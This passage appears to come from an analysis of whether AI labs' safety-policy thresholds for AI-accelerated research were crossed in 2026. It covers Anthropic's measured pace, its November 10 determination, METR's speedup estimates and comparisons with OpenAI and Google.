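The comparison with Anthropic's fastest past pace is very close. Anthropic's 29 points a year fall between the thresholds of about 25 and 30 points calculated earlier for two definitions of a model generation. Anthropic has not chosen a definition, so it could defend saying either that it met the threshold or that it did not.

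The comparison with the expected rate is less favourable to Cotra. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's pace without AI would now be about 1.18 times its old pace, so doubling that pace would mean reaching 2.36x. Correcting for AI assistance in the baseline lowers this requirement to about 2.2x. Both figures are above METR's central estimate but within its confidence interval. On the corrected figures, the counterfactual speedup is about 1.7x. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also put the speedup due to AI at 1.7x in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

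Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend as a forecast. If Anthropic's pace doubles every 18 months while its pace without AI stays the same, its speedup will rise from 1.9x to the required level within about four to six months. Anthropic doesn't specify how far ahead it may look. It has crossed the threshold if it looks six months ahead, but may not have if it considers only its current models.

The size of the speedup surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15x to 1.3x speedup in 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7x speedup from AI was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027.

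### Anthropic's determination of November 10

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe its position to investors. In early November, it wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it filed a second amendment announcing that it had done so. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

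One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the system card concerns what one model can do and the later statement concerns where the company's research is heading. The rule depends heavily on the word "expect". If Anthropic had applied the rule only to observed progress, it might still have concluded on November 10 that the threshold had not been met.

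Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details, but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

The determination called for the policy's plans on security research, logging, alignment tests and an externally reviewed Risk Report. It did not by itself require Anthropic to stop training models. The stricter standard remained a recommendation for the whole industry.

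Any promised delay in development depends on how close Anthropic's competitors are and how strong their safety measures are, and outsiders would find both hard to confirm. The determination also depends on future models, so it is unclear when the duties that apply after a particular model crosses the threshold would begin.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's 5x threshold was much further away, at least for its public models. Five times the 2024 pace is about 68 ECI points a year on Epoch's two lines, or 82 if the baseline is the actual gain in 2024. GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was almost exactly on a trend of 14 points a year, which is about the 2024 pace.

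OpenAI's unreleased models may have been improving faster than its released ones. At Anthropic, including unreleased models raises the measured pace from 18.6 to 29 points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The same factor would put OpenAI at about 22 points a year, a speedup of 1.6x, which is far below 5x. Even Anthropic's 29 points a year would be only about 2.1 times OpenAI's baseline.

OpenAI's High threshold is harder to judge because it concerns help for researchers, not the pace of progress. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which is more than one assistant per researcher by volume. But people still had to intervene in longer tasks, so the agents were not necessarily equivalent to capable mid-career engineers.

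Naam took data on real work from OpenAI and from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These data are relevant to whether AI can do a researcher's job, but they don't show how fast either company is progressing compared with an earlier period. Google's policy gives no dates for its "historical rates", so the company could choose a baseline that gives 1.7x on the industry's public scores or one that gives 1x.
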